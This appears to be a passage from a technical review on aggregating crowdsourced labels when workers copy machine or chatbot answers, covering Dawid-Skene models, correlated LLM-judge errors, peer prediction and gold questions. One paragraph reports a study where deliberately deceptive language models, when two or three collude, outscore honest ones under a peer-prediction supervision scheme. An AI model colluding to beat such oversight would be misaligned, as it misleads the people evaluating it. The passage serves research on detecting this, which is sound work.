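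To find the groups, the method takes each pair of workers and adds up the mismatches in the four-worker test over every choice of the other two. A high total suggests that the pair share a source. A clustering algorithm then sorts the workers into groups, and the method tries different numbers of groups and keeps the number that best fits the covariances. The method is approximate because finding the best grouping exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it quickly for large crowds.

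The method then applies ordinary Dawid-Skene estimation twice. The first time, it treats each group's hidden source as the "truth" and estimates the source's label for each item. The second time, it treats the sources as workers and estimates the true labels from the sources' labels. If the method grouped our two accepters correctly and left the careful workers separate, it would have three sources, with the accepters counting as one vote, and the three-worker formula would correctly give 80%, 90% and 90%.

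Jaffe and colleagues tested the method mainly on computer programs. In one simulation, they created 20 classifiers and 10,000 items, then increased the number of classifiers that shared a source. When up to six shared a source, the method did about as well as one that was given the true structure. With larger groups, it sorted the classifiers incorrectly more often, and its accuracy fell. In crowdsourcing with suggestions, the whole crowd could share a source.

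They also used data from a competition to detect cancer mutations in DNA, where more than a hundred programs from different laboratories judged the same sites. The errors below are averages of the error rates on the two classes:

| Dataset | Majority vote | EM that assumes independence | Vote with the true accuracies | Hidden-source method | Best single program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
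| S2 | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| S3 | 4.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.5% |

The hidden-source method had the lowest error of the four ways of combining answers on every dataset, although the best single program beat it on S2. The vote that used the true accuracies did no better than EM with estimated ones. As with the two accepters, the problem was adding up dependent votes, which better accuracy estimates couldn't fix.

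These programs had judged every site, whereas each crowd worker labels a small part of a batch. The model also assigns each worker exactly one source, so it cannot represent someone who accepts half the suggestions and judges the other items, because that person's labels depend on both the machine's suggestions and the true labels.

*Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) presents enhanced Bayesian classifier combination (EBCC), a model for ordinary crowd data that can handle missing labels and large numbers of workers. EBCC divides each class into hidden subtypes. According to *Exploiting Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Latent Worker/Task Correlation Information* (2020), workers' answers become correlated because each worker performs differently on different subtypes. For example, "harmless" comments might consist of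 plain ones and sarcastic ones. If most workers mistake sarcasm for abuse, they will make the same mistakes on harmless comments, even if their errors are independent within each subtype. Li and colleagues found that EBCC had the highest average accuracy when compared with ten established methods on 17 real datasets.

EBCC could also represent accepted suggestions. Harmless comments that the machine labelled "abusive" would form one subtype, on which all the accepters make the same mistake, and harmless comments that it labelled correctly would form another. But EBCC has to infer the subtypes from the labels, and with two accepters and two careful workers, it could equally well treat the machine's answers as the classes and the true answers as the subtypes. EBCC's good results on real data suggest that the way it usually chooses between such readings suits ordinary crowds, whose shared mistakes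 come from items that are confusing. Those results are weaker evidence about crowds whose shared mistakes come from one machine.

### How many independent votes a group is worth

A simple formula expresses the cost of shared errors as a number of votes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the group contains about as much information as this many independent judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

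Kish's effective sample size is the number of independent votes that a group of correlated judges counts as. Nine judges count as nine votes if they are uncorrelated and as one if they are perfectly correlated. In the example where the workers and the suggestion are all right 80% of the time, the correlation equals the square of the acceptance rate. Nine workers who each accept half the suggestions therefore have a correlation of 0.25 and count as three votes. Such workers can never count as more than four votes (1/0.25), however many the requester hires.

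Similar measurements exist for AI models that act as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes.

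The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated how well independent judges would have done by simulating votes from each model's error rates on items of low, medium and high difficulty. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time. On the real votes, the Dawid-Skene model was right 70.7% of the time, slightly worse than the majority vote. Weighting each model's vote by its accuracy on items with known answers gave 72.2%.

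All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges with the same accuracy. Some answers marked wrong may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the answer key is a majority opinion. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, because even on items where at least 80% of people had agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

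The judges' errors were also correlated in preference comparisons. On 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses from RewardBench, a test set in which one response in each pair is known to be better, the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. On the sentence task, Kohli tried asking the models to reason step by step before answering, which made their errors more alike.

For comparison, Kohli estimated that groups of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks. The estimate draws ten labels at random from the hundred collected for each item, treating the people as interchangeable. It accounts for errors caused by confusing items, but not for the effect of people copying each other or using the same chatbot, so it may be too high for real crowds.

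Newer models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, on 400 RewardBench pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.41 independent votes. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The study also tested five smaller open models with two prompt styles each, which gave ten judges. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.2, and together they provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent votes.

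These figures matter for crowds because workers who secretly use chatbots can share errors even if they use different ones. Suppose three workers, without coordinating, each paste their comparisons into a different one of the three large models and submit the verdicts. If each model is 92% accurate and the correlation between their errors is 0.56, the three-worker formula would rate each worker at about 97%. All three would look like excellent, independent workers, even though their errors were correlated.

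Hossain and colleagues point out that the number of effective votes measures how much information the group has lost and does not predict how often the majority will be right. When they combined six large models with five small ones, the effective votes rose to 3.83, but the majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three large models from different companies. The average correlation can also fall while the majority's answers get worse, if a mistake affects only a small group of judges.

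Ignoring shared errors also makes comparisons between AI systems look more conclusive than they are. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 comparisons from one category of RewardBench and tested whether the ten small judges significantly favoured one side. The result was significant in 79% of the sets when they counted every vote as a separate observation, but in 52% when they counted each pair of responses once.

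Both studies could measure the correlation between errors only because they had an answer key. Without one, a requester can measure how often judges agree but not how often they agree on a wrong answer. Hossain and colleagues recommend buying a small set of trusted answers, using it to estimate the judges' accuracy and shared mistakes, and then using those estimates to choose a voting method for new data.

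## Scoring what a worker adds beyond the machine's answer

A requester who shows workers a machine's suggestions can record them, and one who suspects secret copying can give the same items to a chatbot. These machine answers cost far less than trusted ones. They may be wrong, but they let the requester check whether workers agree with each other more often than the machine's answers alone would explain. Any extra agreement must come from something else, hopefully from workers looking at the items. Methods for measuring it come from research on peer prediction, which scores a worker by how informative their answers are about other workers' answers.

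### Paying for informative agreement

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005 as a way to pay people for honest reports that nobody can check. Their scheme pays a worker more when their answer helps predict another worker's. It requires the requester to already know how closely honest workers' answers are related, which is rarely realistic.

A simpler scheme, output agreement, needs no such knowledge. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes it as scoring workers by how often their answers match another worker's. But if 95% of comments are harmless, two workers who answer "harmless" every time will always match.

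Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a remedy for yes/no items. They treated a worker's accuracy as partly a choice, since it depends on effort that the requester can't see. Their scheme pays a worker for agreeing with a colleague on the same item and deducts the same amount when the worker's answer on one item matches the colleague's answer on a different item. On average, the score is

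score = agreement on the same item − agreement across different items

The two workers who always answer "harmless" agree 100% of the time on the same item and 100% of the time across items, so they score zero. If half the true answers are yes, two workers who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of items and match across items 50% of the time, which gives them 0.32. With independent errors, the score for yes/no items is also

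score = 2 × π × (1 − π) × J₁ × J₂

where π is the share of items whose true answer is yes and *J* is a worker's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, the quantity that Raykar and Yu square to detect spammers. Anyone who counts as a spammer on their measure therefore scores zero with any colleague.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends the scheme to more than two answers and calls the result correlated agreement. It counts two different answers as agreeing if honest workers give that pair to the same item more often than chance would predict. For example, "A is clearly better" and "A is slightly better" might count as agreement in a preference comparison. The paper proves that no combination of strategies earns more than honest reporting, and that answering without looking at the item earns strictly less. The proof assumes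 that a worker who makes no effort learns nothing about the item.

### The trouble with a cheap shared signal

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue against that assumption in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Their main example is students who grade each other's essays. A student who doesn't read an essay can still see how long it is and how neatly it is laid out, and so can every other student. If they all grade by length, their grades will agree on the same essay and differ between essays, just as honest grades do.

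A scheme that relies only on workers' reports must pay the same for any two sources of answers with the same statistical pattern. If one source takes effort and the other doesn't, every worker is better off when they all use the effortless one. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that any scheme that works without advance knowledge of the answers' distribution will, in some circumstances, leave every worker worse off for working honestly than for using a lazy alternative.

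A shared suggestion makes the lazy alternative easy to find. Suppose the suggestion is right 80% of the time and careful workers are right 90% of the time, with yes and no equally common as true answers:

| Pair of workers | Agree on the same item | Agree across items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful workers | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| One careful worker and one accepter | 74% | 50% | 0.24 |
| Two accepters | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

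If one worker accepts the machine's suggestions while the others judge items carefully, that worker earns less than the others. But if all the workers accept the suggestions, they earn more than if they had all judged carefully, even before counting the effort saved. A worker who then starts judging items loses money.

Evidence is mixed on whether real workers exploit such schemes. Wortman Vaughan cites an experiment in which workers coordinated on incorrect reports, while Gao and colleagues list three studies in which people mostly reported truthfully. Shnayder and colleagues note that one of the studies that found mostly truthful reporting offered many possible answers, which made coordination harder. All these experiments predate chatbots, which let workers coordinate without intending to.

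Gao and colleagues propose checking some answers against trusted ones. They prove that paying a flat rate for the unchecked answers requires fewer checks than scoring them with any of the peer prediction schemes they examined.

Language models can coordinate too. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to score models' answers to questions in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and law. A small "expert" model estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing a second model's answer. The second model's score is the increase in log probability, so a model scores well if its answers help predict its peers' answers.

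In the training experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, which recovered most of the lost accuracy even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

Performance depended heavily on the subject and on who else was answering. The average score's correlation with accuracy was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In a group of four models with a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored higher. With a much smaller expert, the results were better for two deceptive models and mixed for three. Qiu and colleagues' theoretical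 guarantee covers a model that deceives alone, and they leave collusion as an open problem.

### Grouping items by the machine's answer

If the requester knows the cheap signal, or something close to it, the score can exclude the agreement it causes. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, designed a method that does this. (They are a different team from the one that designed the spectral start for EM.) It works as follows:

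1. Ask a language model to answer the items, or a sample of them.
2. Group the items by the model's answer, so that all the items it answered "yes" are together.
3. Within each group, work out which pairs of answers count as agreement. For most yes/no tasks, only identical answers do.
4. For each of the worker's items, pick a random colleague who answered it too, and add one point if the two agree.
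5. Pick another item from the same group that the colleague answered. Subtract one point if the worker's answer to the original item agrees with the colleague's answer to this one.
6. Average the points within each group, then average the groups, giving more weight to larger ones.

The grouping matters because an accepter gives the same answer throughout a group, such as "yes" to every item in the "yes" group. If the machine is right 80% of the time, a careful worker with 90% accuracy answers "yes" to 74% of that group. The two workers therefore agree on 74% of items, and their answers to different items also match 74% of the time. The score is the first rate minus the second, which is zero. Two accepters also score zero, because both rates are 100%.

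Two careful workers still agree on 82% of items within a group. They match across items 61.5% of the time, since most items in the group have the same true answer, and their score is 0.205. (The theory in the paper uses a measure called total variation, which adds up the differences for all four combinations of answers and gives 0.41 for the same pair.)

For workers who accept only some suggestions, the average score is

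score = 2 × q × (1 − q) × (1 − a₁) × h₁ × (1 − a₂) × h₂

Here *q* is the machine's accuracy, *a* is a worker's acceptance rate, and *h* is their reliability on the items they judge. A worker who accepts half the suggestions gets half the score they would get with the same colleague if they judged every item. Colleagues paired with that worker also lose points, so scores are comparable only if workers face a similar mix of colleagues.

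The formula also shows that the score depends on accuracy as well as effort. When paired with a careful colleague, a worker who accepts half the suggestions and is right on 90% of the other items scores 0.10, the same as one who judges every item and is right 70% of the time.

Using a machine sensibly does not lower a worker's score. Suppose a worker is certain and right on 80% of items and has no idea about the other 20%. Guessing on those would give them 90% accuracy. Copying the machine's answers instead would raise their accuracy to 96% and leave their score unchanged, because neither a guess nor a copied answer adds anything to the machine's answer.

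### How well it found simulated cheaters

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of real labels. In the first, each of 3,459 social media comments had labels from five MTurk workers, who judged whether it was hateful, offensive or toxic. Each worker labelled 73 comments on average. The second contained 10,461 comparisons of two chatbot answers. Two ordinary workers and two experts recruited on Prolific judged each comparison on a five-point scale, and each person judged about 180.

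Neither dataset records who cheated, so the researchers treated everyone as honest and replaced some people's labels with artificial ones. They simulated three kinds of cheater:

- Copiers gave a language model's answer to every item.
- Random clickers drew each answer at random according to how common it was in the dataset.
- Biased workers gave the commonest answer 90% of the time and clicked at random otherwise.

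Copiers made up 0% to 20% of the crowd, and the shares of the other two kinds varied independently over the same range. The requester's answers came from a separate run of the model the copiers used.

The measure of success was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen honest worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance.

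When the copiers used GPT-4, the Dawid-Skene model had an average AUC of 0.68 on the preference comparisons, and the new method had 0.85. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, the Dawid-Skene model's AUC was 0.41 or lower, so it ranked cheaters above honest workers more often than not. The corresponding cutoff for the new method was 0.77.

Even a score with an AUC of 0.85 misclassifies many workers. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a requester willing to lose 10% of the honest workers would catch about 57% of the cheaters. With an AUC of 0.68, the requester would catch about 27%. Some real workers scored lower than the average cheater. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these workers may have had hard items or been cheating too.

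The advantage over the Dawid-Skene model depended on the task and on which model the copiers used. The table gives the average AUC for the preference comparisons and the toxicity labels. "Plain" is ordinary correlated agreement, which doesn't use the machine's answers, and "grouped" is the new method.

| Model copied | Preference: Dawid-Skene | Preference: plain | Preference: grouped | Toxicity: Dawid-Skene | Toxicity: plain | Toxicity: grouped |
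|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

When workers copy their answers from GPT-4, the new method's lead over the Dawid-Skene model is much smaller on toxicity than on preferences. The lead is smaller still for hateful and offensive comments, at 0.85 against 0.81 and 0.94 against 0.89. When workers copy from the four weaker models, the Dawid-Skene model does as well or better on preferences, but the new method is clearly ahead on toxicity.

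A plausible explanation for the preference results is that workers who copied GPT-4 looked excellent, while those who copied weaker models looked poor. Before the researchers took the machine's answers into account, GPT-4's verdicts were more closely related to a person's than two experts' verdicts were to each other. The weaker models' preferences were probably less like people's, so the Dawid-Skene model, which is good at detecting poor workers, could catch anyone who copied them. The GPT-4 results are more worrying for a requester today, because a current chatbot is more likely to give answers that pass for good human work.

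Zhang and colleagues also found that the Dawid-Skene model often does better when all the cheaters are random or biased, and that it works well when copiers are few or each uses a different model. Their comparison may understate how well Dawid-Skene can do, because they ranked workers by estimated overall accuracy, which overrates biased cheaters, instead of by a score like Raykar and Yu's.

Plain correlated agreement is a cleaner comparison because it differs from the new method only in ignoring the machine's answers. Using those answers raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.15 in every row for both tasks. The only exception in the full results was hateful comments with GPT-3.5 copiers, where plain correlated agreement scored 0.90 and the new method scored 0.89.

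The requester doesn't always need a machine answer for every item. With copiers fixed at 15% of the crowd, machine answers for half the items were enough to beat plain agreement in every case except, again, hateful comments with GPT-3.5. Where human and machine labels differed clearly, a fifth of the items could be enough.

### When the method can fail

The requester's model has to resemble the one the workers copy. Zhang and colleagues found that when the models differed, copiers' answers often remained related to honest workers' answers, even within a group. Using the same model weakened this relationship but did not remove it, because a model's answers vary between runs and one run shows only part of how it tends to answer.

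The theory requires honest workers to have more in common with each other, within a group, than copiers have with honest workers or with one another. This held in nearly every test where the requester used the copiers' model. The exception was GPT-4 on preference comparisons, where two copiers had slightly more in common than two honest workers did (0.256 against 0.225 on the total variation scale). The method still worked there, presumably because copiers were at most a fifth of the crowd and were mostly compared with honest workers. If most of the crowd copied GPT-4, the copiers could score higher than the honest workers.

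A requester who doesn't know which chatbot the workers use can calculate the score once for each likely model and keep the lowest result. Honest workers should score reasonably well every time, while a copier should score badly when the calculation uses the model they copied. Zhang and colleagues tested this with copiers who each picked one of two models, and it remained the most consistent method.

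They consider it less of a problem if every copier uses a different model, since the copiers would then disagree and look like outliers. That assumption was reasonable for the models they tested, but it is less safe now that models from different companies share many of their mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues found.

People must also share information that the machine lacks. As the machine's accuracy rises, the factor 2 × q × (1 − q) shrinks, which lowers everyone's score. Two careful workers with 90% accuracy score 0.205 when the machine is right 80% of the time, 0.094 at 92%, and 0.037 at 97%. For a worker with 180 items and one comparison across items for each, chance alone shifts the score by about 0.04, so with a very accurate machine the requester would struggle to tell careful workers from copiers.

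If the machine is better than the workers, the score can reward the wrong people. Suppose the machine is always right, and the careful workers all misread the same 10% of items. Within a group, they agree on every item, but their answers to different items match only 82% of the time, so they score 0.18 for making the same mistakes. An accepter, who is right every time, scores 0. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this danger and recommend the method only where human judgement is the standard, such as subjective ratings.

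The method is also vulnerable to workers who combine their own judgement with the machine's answer. Its main guarantee covers workers who, on each item, either report their honest judgement or give an answer that doesn't depend on it. A worker could instead label a comment themselves, get a chatbot's label, and answer "abusive" if either label is "abusive".

If the requester has the exact suggestion the worker saw, this can't raise the score. With a secret chatbot, it can. Take the comments that the requester's model calls harmless, and suppose 20% of them are really abusive. The workers' chatbot calls 10% of this group abusive, but picks them without regard to which ones really are. Pairs of workers would then get these scores on the group:

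| Both workers | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge every comment | 90% | 0.20 |
| Copy the chatbot | 74% | 0.18 |
| Answer "abusive" if either they or the chatbot think so | 83% | 0.28 |

The blenders get the highest score even though their labels are worse than the honest workers'. They would lose points on comments that the requester's model classifies as abusive, so the trick works only if most of the batch is in the harmless group. Zhang and colleagues regard such strategies as impractical and closer to sabotage than laziness. They also say that catching them might require many trusted answers.

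All of this evidence comes from simulated cheaters. Real ones may copy the chatbot's answers on only some items, edit them, or switch between models. The five language models date from 2022 to 2024, and there seems to be no replication with 2026 models. The original results may not hold now, because of the newer models' accuracy and the similarity of their mistakes.

### Fitting the Dawid-Skene model by suggestion

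Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work could add the machine's answers to methods such as EM. One simple way is to group the items by the machine's suggested answer, fit the Dawid-Skene model separately to each group, and compare each worker's error-rate tables across groups. The rest of this section explores that idea with calculations, not experimental results.

Machine suggestions break the assumption that workers' errors are independent once the true answer is known. Splitting the items into groups by suggested answer restores this assumption if workers accept suggestions independently of one another. Everyone who accepts within a group gives the same answer, so one worker's acceptance no longer helps to predict another's errors.

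Consider the items whose true answer is yes. A worker with acceptance rate *a* and accuracy *r* on the items they judge answers "yes" with these probabilities:

- When the suggestion is "yes": a + (1 − a) × r
- When the suggestion is "no": (1 − a) × r

The difference is *a*. Dividing the second line by 1 − a then gives *r*, so the requester can separate how often a worker accepts suggestions from how well they judge:

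| Worker | Right when the suggestion is right | Right when it is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every item and is right on 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Accepts half the suggestions and is right on 90% of the rest | 95% | 45% | 50 points |
| Accepts every suggestion | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The first two workers both scored 0.10 under the grouped agreement method. The difference distinguishes them, but it still can't separate a lazy worker from an anchored one.

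The separate tables also correct the confidence placed in the workers' combined votes. In the earlier example of three workers who each accept half the suggestions, the ordinary model gave a unanimous answer a 99.6% chance of being right. When all three workers agree with the suggestion, the separate tables give the correct figure, 93.1%. They also give more weight to a vote against the suggestion than to one that matches it. If the suggestion is "yes", a "no" vote multiplies the odds of a true "no" by 4, while a "yes" vote multiplies the odds of a true "yes" by only 1.5.

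The method needs plenty of wrong suggestions, because accepters and careful workers differ most on those items. Suppose a worker labels 500 items and accepts half the suggestions, and the machine is right on 80% of the items. Even if the requester knew every true answer, the estimated acceptance rate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the machine were right 95% of the time, only 25 suggestions would be wrong, and the standard error would double to 10 points. With 73 items, the average in the toxicity data, it would be about 13 points at 80% machine accuracy. Estimating the true answers adds further uncertainty.

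Each group also needs at least three workers who judge some of the items themselves, because a worker who accepts everything provides no information within a group. If every worker accepts everything, nothing can be estimated. With ten possible answers, each worker also has ten tables to estimate, with 1,000 entries in total. A requester with limited data could instead assume that each worker's acceptance rate and accuracy are the same for all items, and estimate just those two numbers per worker.

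Majority vote, the usual starting point for EM, also becomes unreliable. When the suggestion is wrong, the worker in the middle row of the table is right only 45% of the time. A majority of three such workers would endorse the wrong suggestion on 57% of those items, which could start the algorithm near the wrong solution.

When workers copy secretly, the requester has to guess what the chatbot suggested, which lowers the estimate of how much they copy. If the requester's model matches the workers' chatbot 90% of the time, regardless of the true answer, someone who copies half their answers will appear to copy 40%. Any shared mistakes that remain within the groups will also distort the Dawid-Skene model's estimates, as before.

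Hard items distort the estimate in the other direction. Items the machine gets wrong are often hard for people too, so a careful worker who never sees a suggestion might correctly label 95% of the items the machine gets right and 70% of those it gets wrong. The 25-point difference would look like a 25% acceptance rate.

A requester who controls the suggestions can correct for this by hiding them on a random share of each worker's items. The difference on those items shows how much is due to difficulty. If the difference is 25 points with suggestions hidden and 40 points with them shown, the acceptance rate is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 20%. This correction works only for suggestions on the form, because the requester can't hide a chatbot that workers consult in secret.

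## Checks that use outside information

To prove which workers are right, a requester needs information from outside the labels, usually from a set of gold questions. Neither agreement among workers nor a chatbot's answers can prove it.

### Gold questions

Gold questions measure accuracy directly, without any assumption about how workers' errors are related, but the measurement is rough when there are only a few questions. Suppose a requester mixes ten into a worker's batch and sets a pass mark of eight. A worker who is right 90% of the time will fail 7% of the time, and one who is right 60% of the time will pass 17% of the time. Someone who clicks at random on yes/no items will pass 5.5% of the time. If that person opens ten accounts, there is a 43% chance that at least one passes.

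With 40 questions and the same 80% pass mark, only 1.6% of workers who are 90% accurate would fail, and 0.6% of those who are 60% accurate would pass. But workers in the toxicity data that Zhang and colleagues used labelled 73 items on average, so the test would be more than half as long as the job.

Workers can defeat gold questions by identifying them. If 50 workers each label 200 items from a batch of 2,000, an ordinary item reaches five of them on average, while a gold question given to everyone reaches all 50. Workers who compare the items they received will soon see which ones are gold questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, warn that having too few gold questions leaves the system open to attack, and recommend using a few tens to a hundred.

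A worker with a chatbot doesn't need to recognise anything. If the chatbot answers the gold questions correctly, the copier passes.

### Choosing gold questions for preference data

Many preference comparisons have no right answer to test against. In one example from Liu, Cai and colleagues, the prompt asks for the history of the bed and both responses are competent summaries, so a worker's choice doesn't show whether they read them. Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that a gold question should have a nearly certain answer and look like the ordinary items around it.

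To find such questions cheaply, they run an existing reward model over the unlabelled pairs. The model's scores give a probability *P* that people would prefer the first response, and the certainty of the pair is

certainty = 2 × |*P* − 0.5|

The pairs with the highest certainty become candidates. On most of the six preference datasets examined, the reward model's choice matched the recorded choice for over 90% of the pairs in the most certain tenth.

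Some answer keys may still be wrong, which hurts good workers. If one key in ten were wrong, the 90% worker in the earlier example would fail the ten-question test 26% of the time on average instead of 7%. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that experts screen the candidates before use.

In a test of the method, 90 Prolific workers each chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Half the workers got gold questions that the reward model had picked. The other half got the same two pairs with an added instruction, such as "Please select Response 1 to receive the bonus". Anyone who got both gold questions right earned a bonus worth half the base pay.

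| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: passed | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: failed |
|---|---|---|
| Picked by the reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

In both groups, workers who passed were more accurate than those who failed, by 11 points for the ordinary-looking questions and 7 points for the others. The four-point difference is weak evidence in favour of the ordinary-looking questions, because each worker judged only seven other pairs. Even if half of each group had passed, chance alone would typically shift that difference by about five points.

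Workers who failed the check of two gold questions were still right on about four pairs in five, so rejecting their work would discard mostly good labels. Passing also proves little, because someone clicking at random would get both questions right a quarter of the time. Every worker was offered the same bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the money made anyone more careful.

Selecting pairs by machine certainty also means that a worker who pastes them into a chatbot will probably pass, because they are the pairs a machine finds easiest. The test is therefore better at finding workers who click at random than workers who copy a chatbot's answers.

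### Expert checks and pay

A requester can have an expert judge a sample of each worker's ordinary items instead of planting questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show why this works badly for preferences. Suppose 77% of careful people, experts included, would choose the same response in each pair. A fully attentive worker will then agree with the expert on 65% of pairs, and a worker who clicks at random on a fifth of the pairs will agree on 62%. The expert would have to judge roughly 1,000 pairs for this three-point gap to reach two standard errors. If 97% of careful people would make the same choice, the two workers would agree with the expert on 94% and 85% of pairs, and about 60 pairs would be enough.

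Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how well an ideal test could perform on four real preference datasets. On three of them, it would need between 100 and 500 comparisons per worker to reach reasonable error rates. On the fourth, where most preferences were clear, far fewer were enough. For a worker who makes 1,000 comparisons a week, a weekly check could require a few hundred expert judgements. A company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling. Liu, Wang and colleagues instead propose asking workers some questions twice.

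A company that checks workers' labels must also decide how the results affect pay. The most common scheme pays a fixed bonus to anyone who reaches a pass mark, but workers can adjust their effort to suit it. With 400 gold questions and an 80% pass mark, a worker who is right 85% of the time passes more than 99% of the time, so raising their accuracy to 95% would add almost nothing to their expected pay. Workers therefore have good reason to aim only a little above the pass mark.

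Pay that rises steadily with the score keeps rewarding extra care. The paper compares the two schemes by how much worse off the company is than if it could see each worker's quality directly. With *n* checked items, the loss shrinks in proportion to

- 1 / √(*n* × log *n*) with a pass-or-fail bonus
- 1 / *n* with pay proportional to the score

Going from 25 checked items to 100 therefore cuts the first loss to about 42% of its former size and the second to 25%. The paper also proves that no pay scheme can improve on the 1 / *n* rate. These rates don't determine which scheme costs less for a particular small *n*.

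The result depends on workers disliking uncertain pay. If they cared only about average earnings, the noise in a short test wouldn't matter, and the company could get the ideal result with very few checks. The model also assumes that workers who make no effort guess at random, so it leaves out workers who copy a good chatbot and would collect the money under either pay scheme.

### Planted and withheld suggestions

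When workers see a machine's suggestions, the requester can make gold questions more informative by showing wrong suggestions on some of them. A worker who keeps 17 of 20 planted errors has accepted 85% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 95%. Even a true rate of 64% would be a bad sign.

Some of those 17 could be honest mistakes. If the worker would have given the same wrong answers on 10% of these items without help, the share accepted without independent judgement is (0.85 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 83%. Honest mistakes matter much more for a worker who kept only 6 of the 20. That worker's share is 22% if they would have given the same wrong answers on 10% of the items without help, and zero if the rate is 30%.

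Planting errors in the machine's suggestions reduces the number of trusted answers the requester needs. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the requester would need about 200 gold questions to find 20 natural errors. However, adding 20 planted errors to a batch of 200 suggestions lowers the batch's accuracy from 90% to 82%, and workers who notice may stop trusting the good suggestions.

The errors also need to be the right difficulty. In the experiment on companies' greenhouse gas figures, participants caught most simple slips but missed most errors that they needed the reporting rules to spot. A worker who misses a simple slip probably didn't look, but a worker who tried may still miss a hard error. However, checks that rely on simple slips are also the easiest to game, since a worker can skim for anything absurd and accept the rest. A worker secretly using a chatbot would also catch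 many of these slips.

Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used a related design when they relabelled VGGSound, a test set of 15,446 ten-second video clips. Workers on MTurk saw an average of 30 machine-proposed labels per clip and marked the ones they could see or hear. The researchers had set a loose standard for proposing labels, so most of the proposals were wrong. Each batch of 20 clips contained two with trusted labels, and the researchers rejected any batch with an F1 score below 25% on those two. If two of 30 proposals are right, a worker who ticks all 30 scores 12.5% and fails.

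The pass mark was lenient, though. A worker who ticked both right labels and ten wrong ones would score 29%. After the crowd finished, an automatic check flagged 3,616 clips. Many of their labels were wrong, and volunteers with a computer science background corrected them.

Hiding suggestions on a random share of items, as in the earlier correction for difficulty, also gives an estimate that requires no known answers. Let *g* be how often the worker's answer matches the machine's hidden answer, and *s* how often it matches when the suggestion is visible. A worker with acceptance rate *a* matches on all the items they accept and on a share *g* of the others, so *s* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *g*. Rearranging gives

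*a* = (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

A worker who matches 74% of hidden suggestions and 87% of visible ones has an acceptance rate of (0.87 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 50%. The requester must choose at random which items have their suggestions hidden. If only hard items had hidden suggestions, the difference between the two match rates would partly reflect difficulty.

Withholding requires many more items than planting. If this worker labels 200 items, half of them without suggestions, the estimate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. With 1,000 items, the standard error falls to about 7 points. The requester also loses any help the suggestions would have given on the items where they are withheld. But the suggestions can't influence the answers to those items, as the Dawid-Skene model requires.

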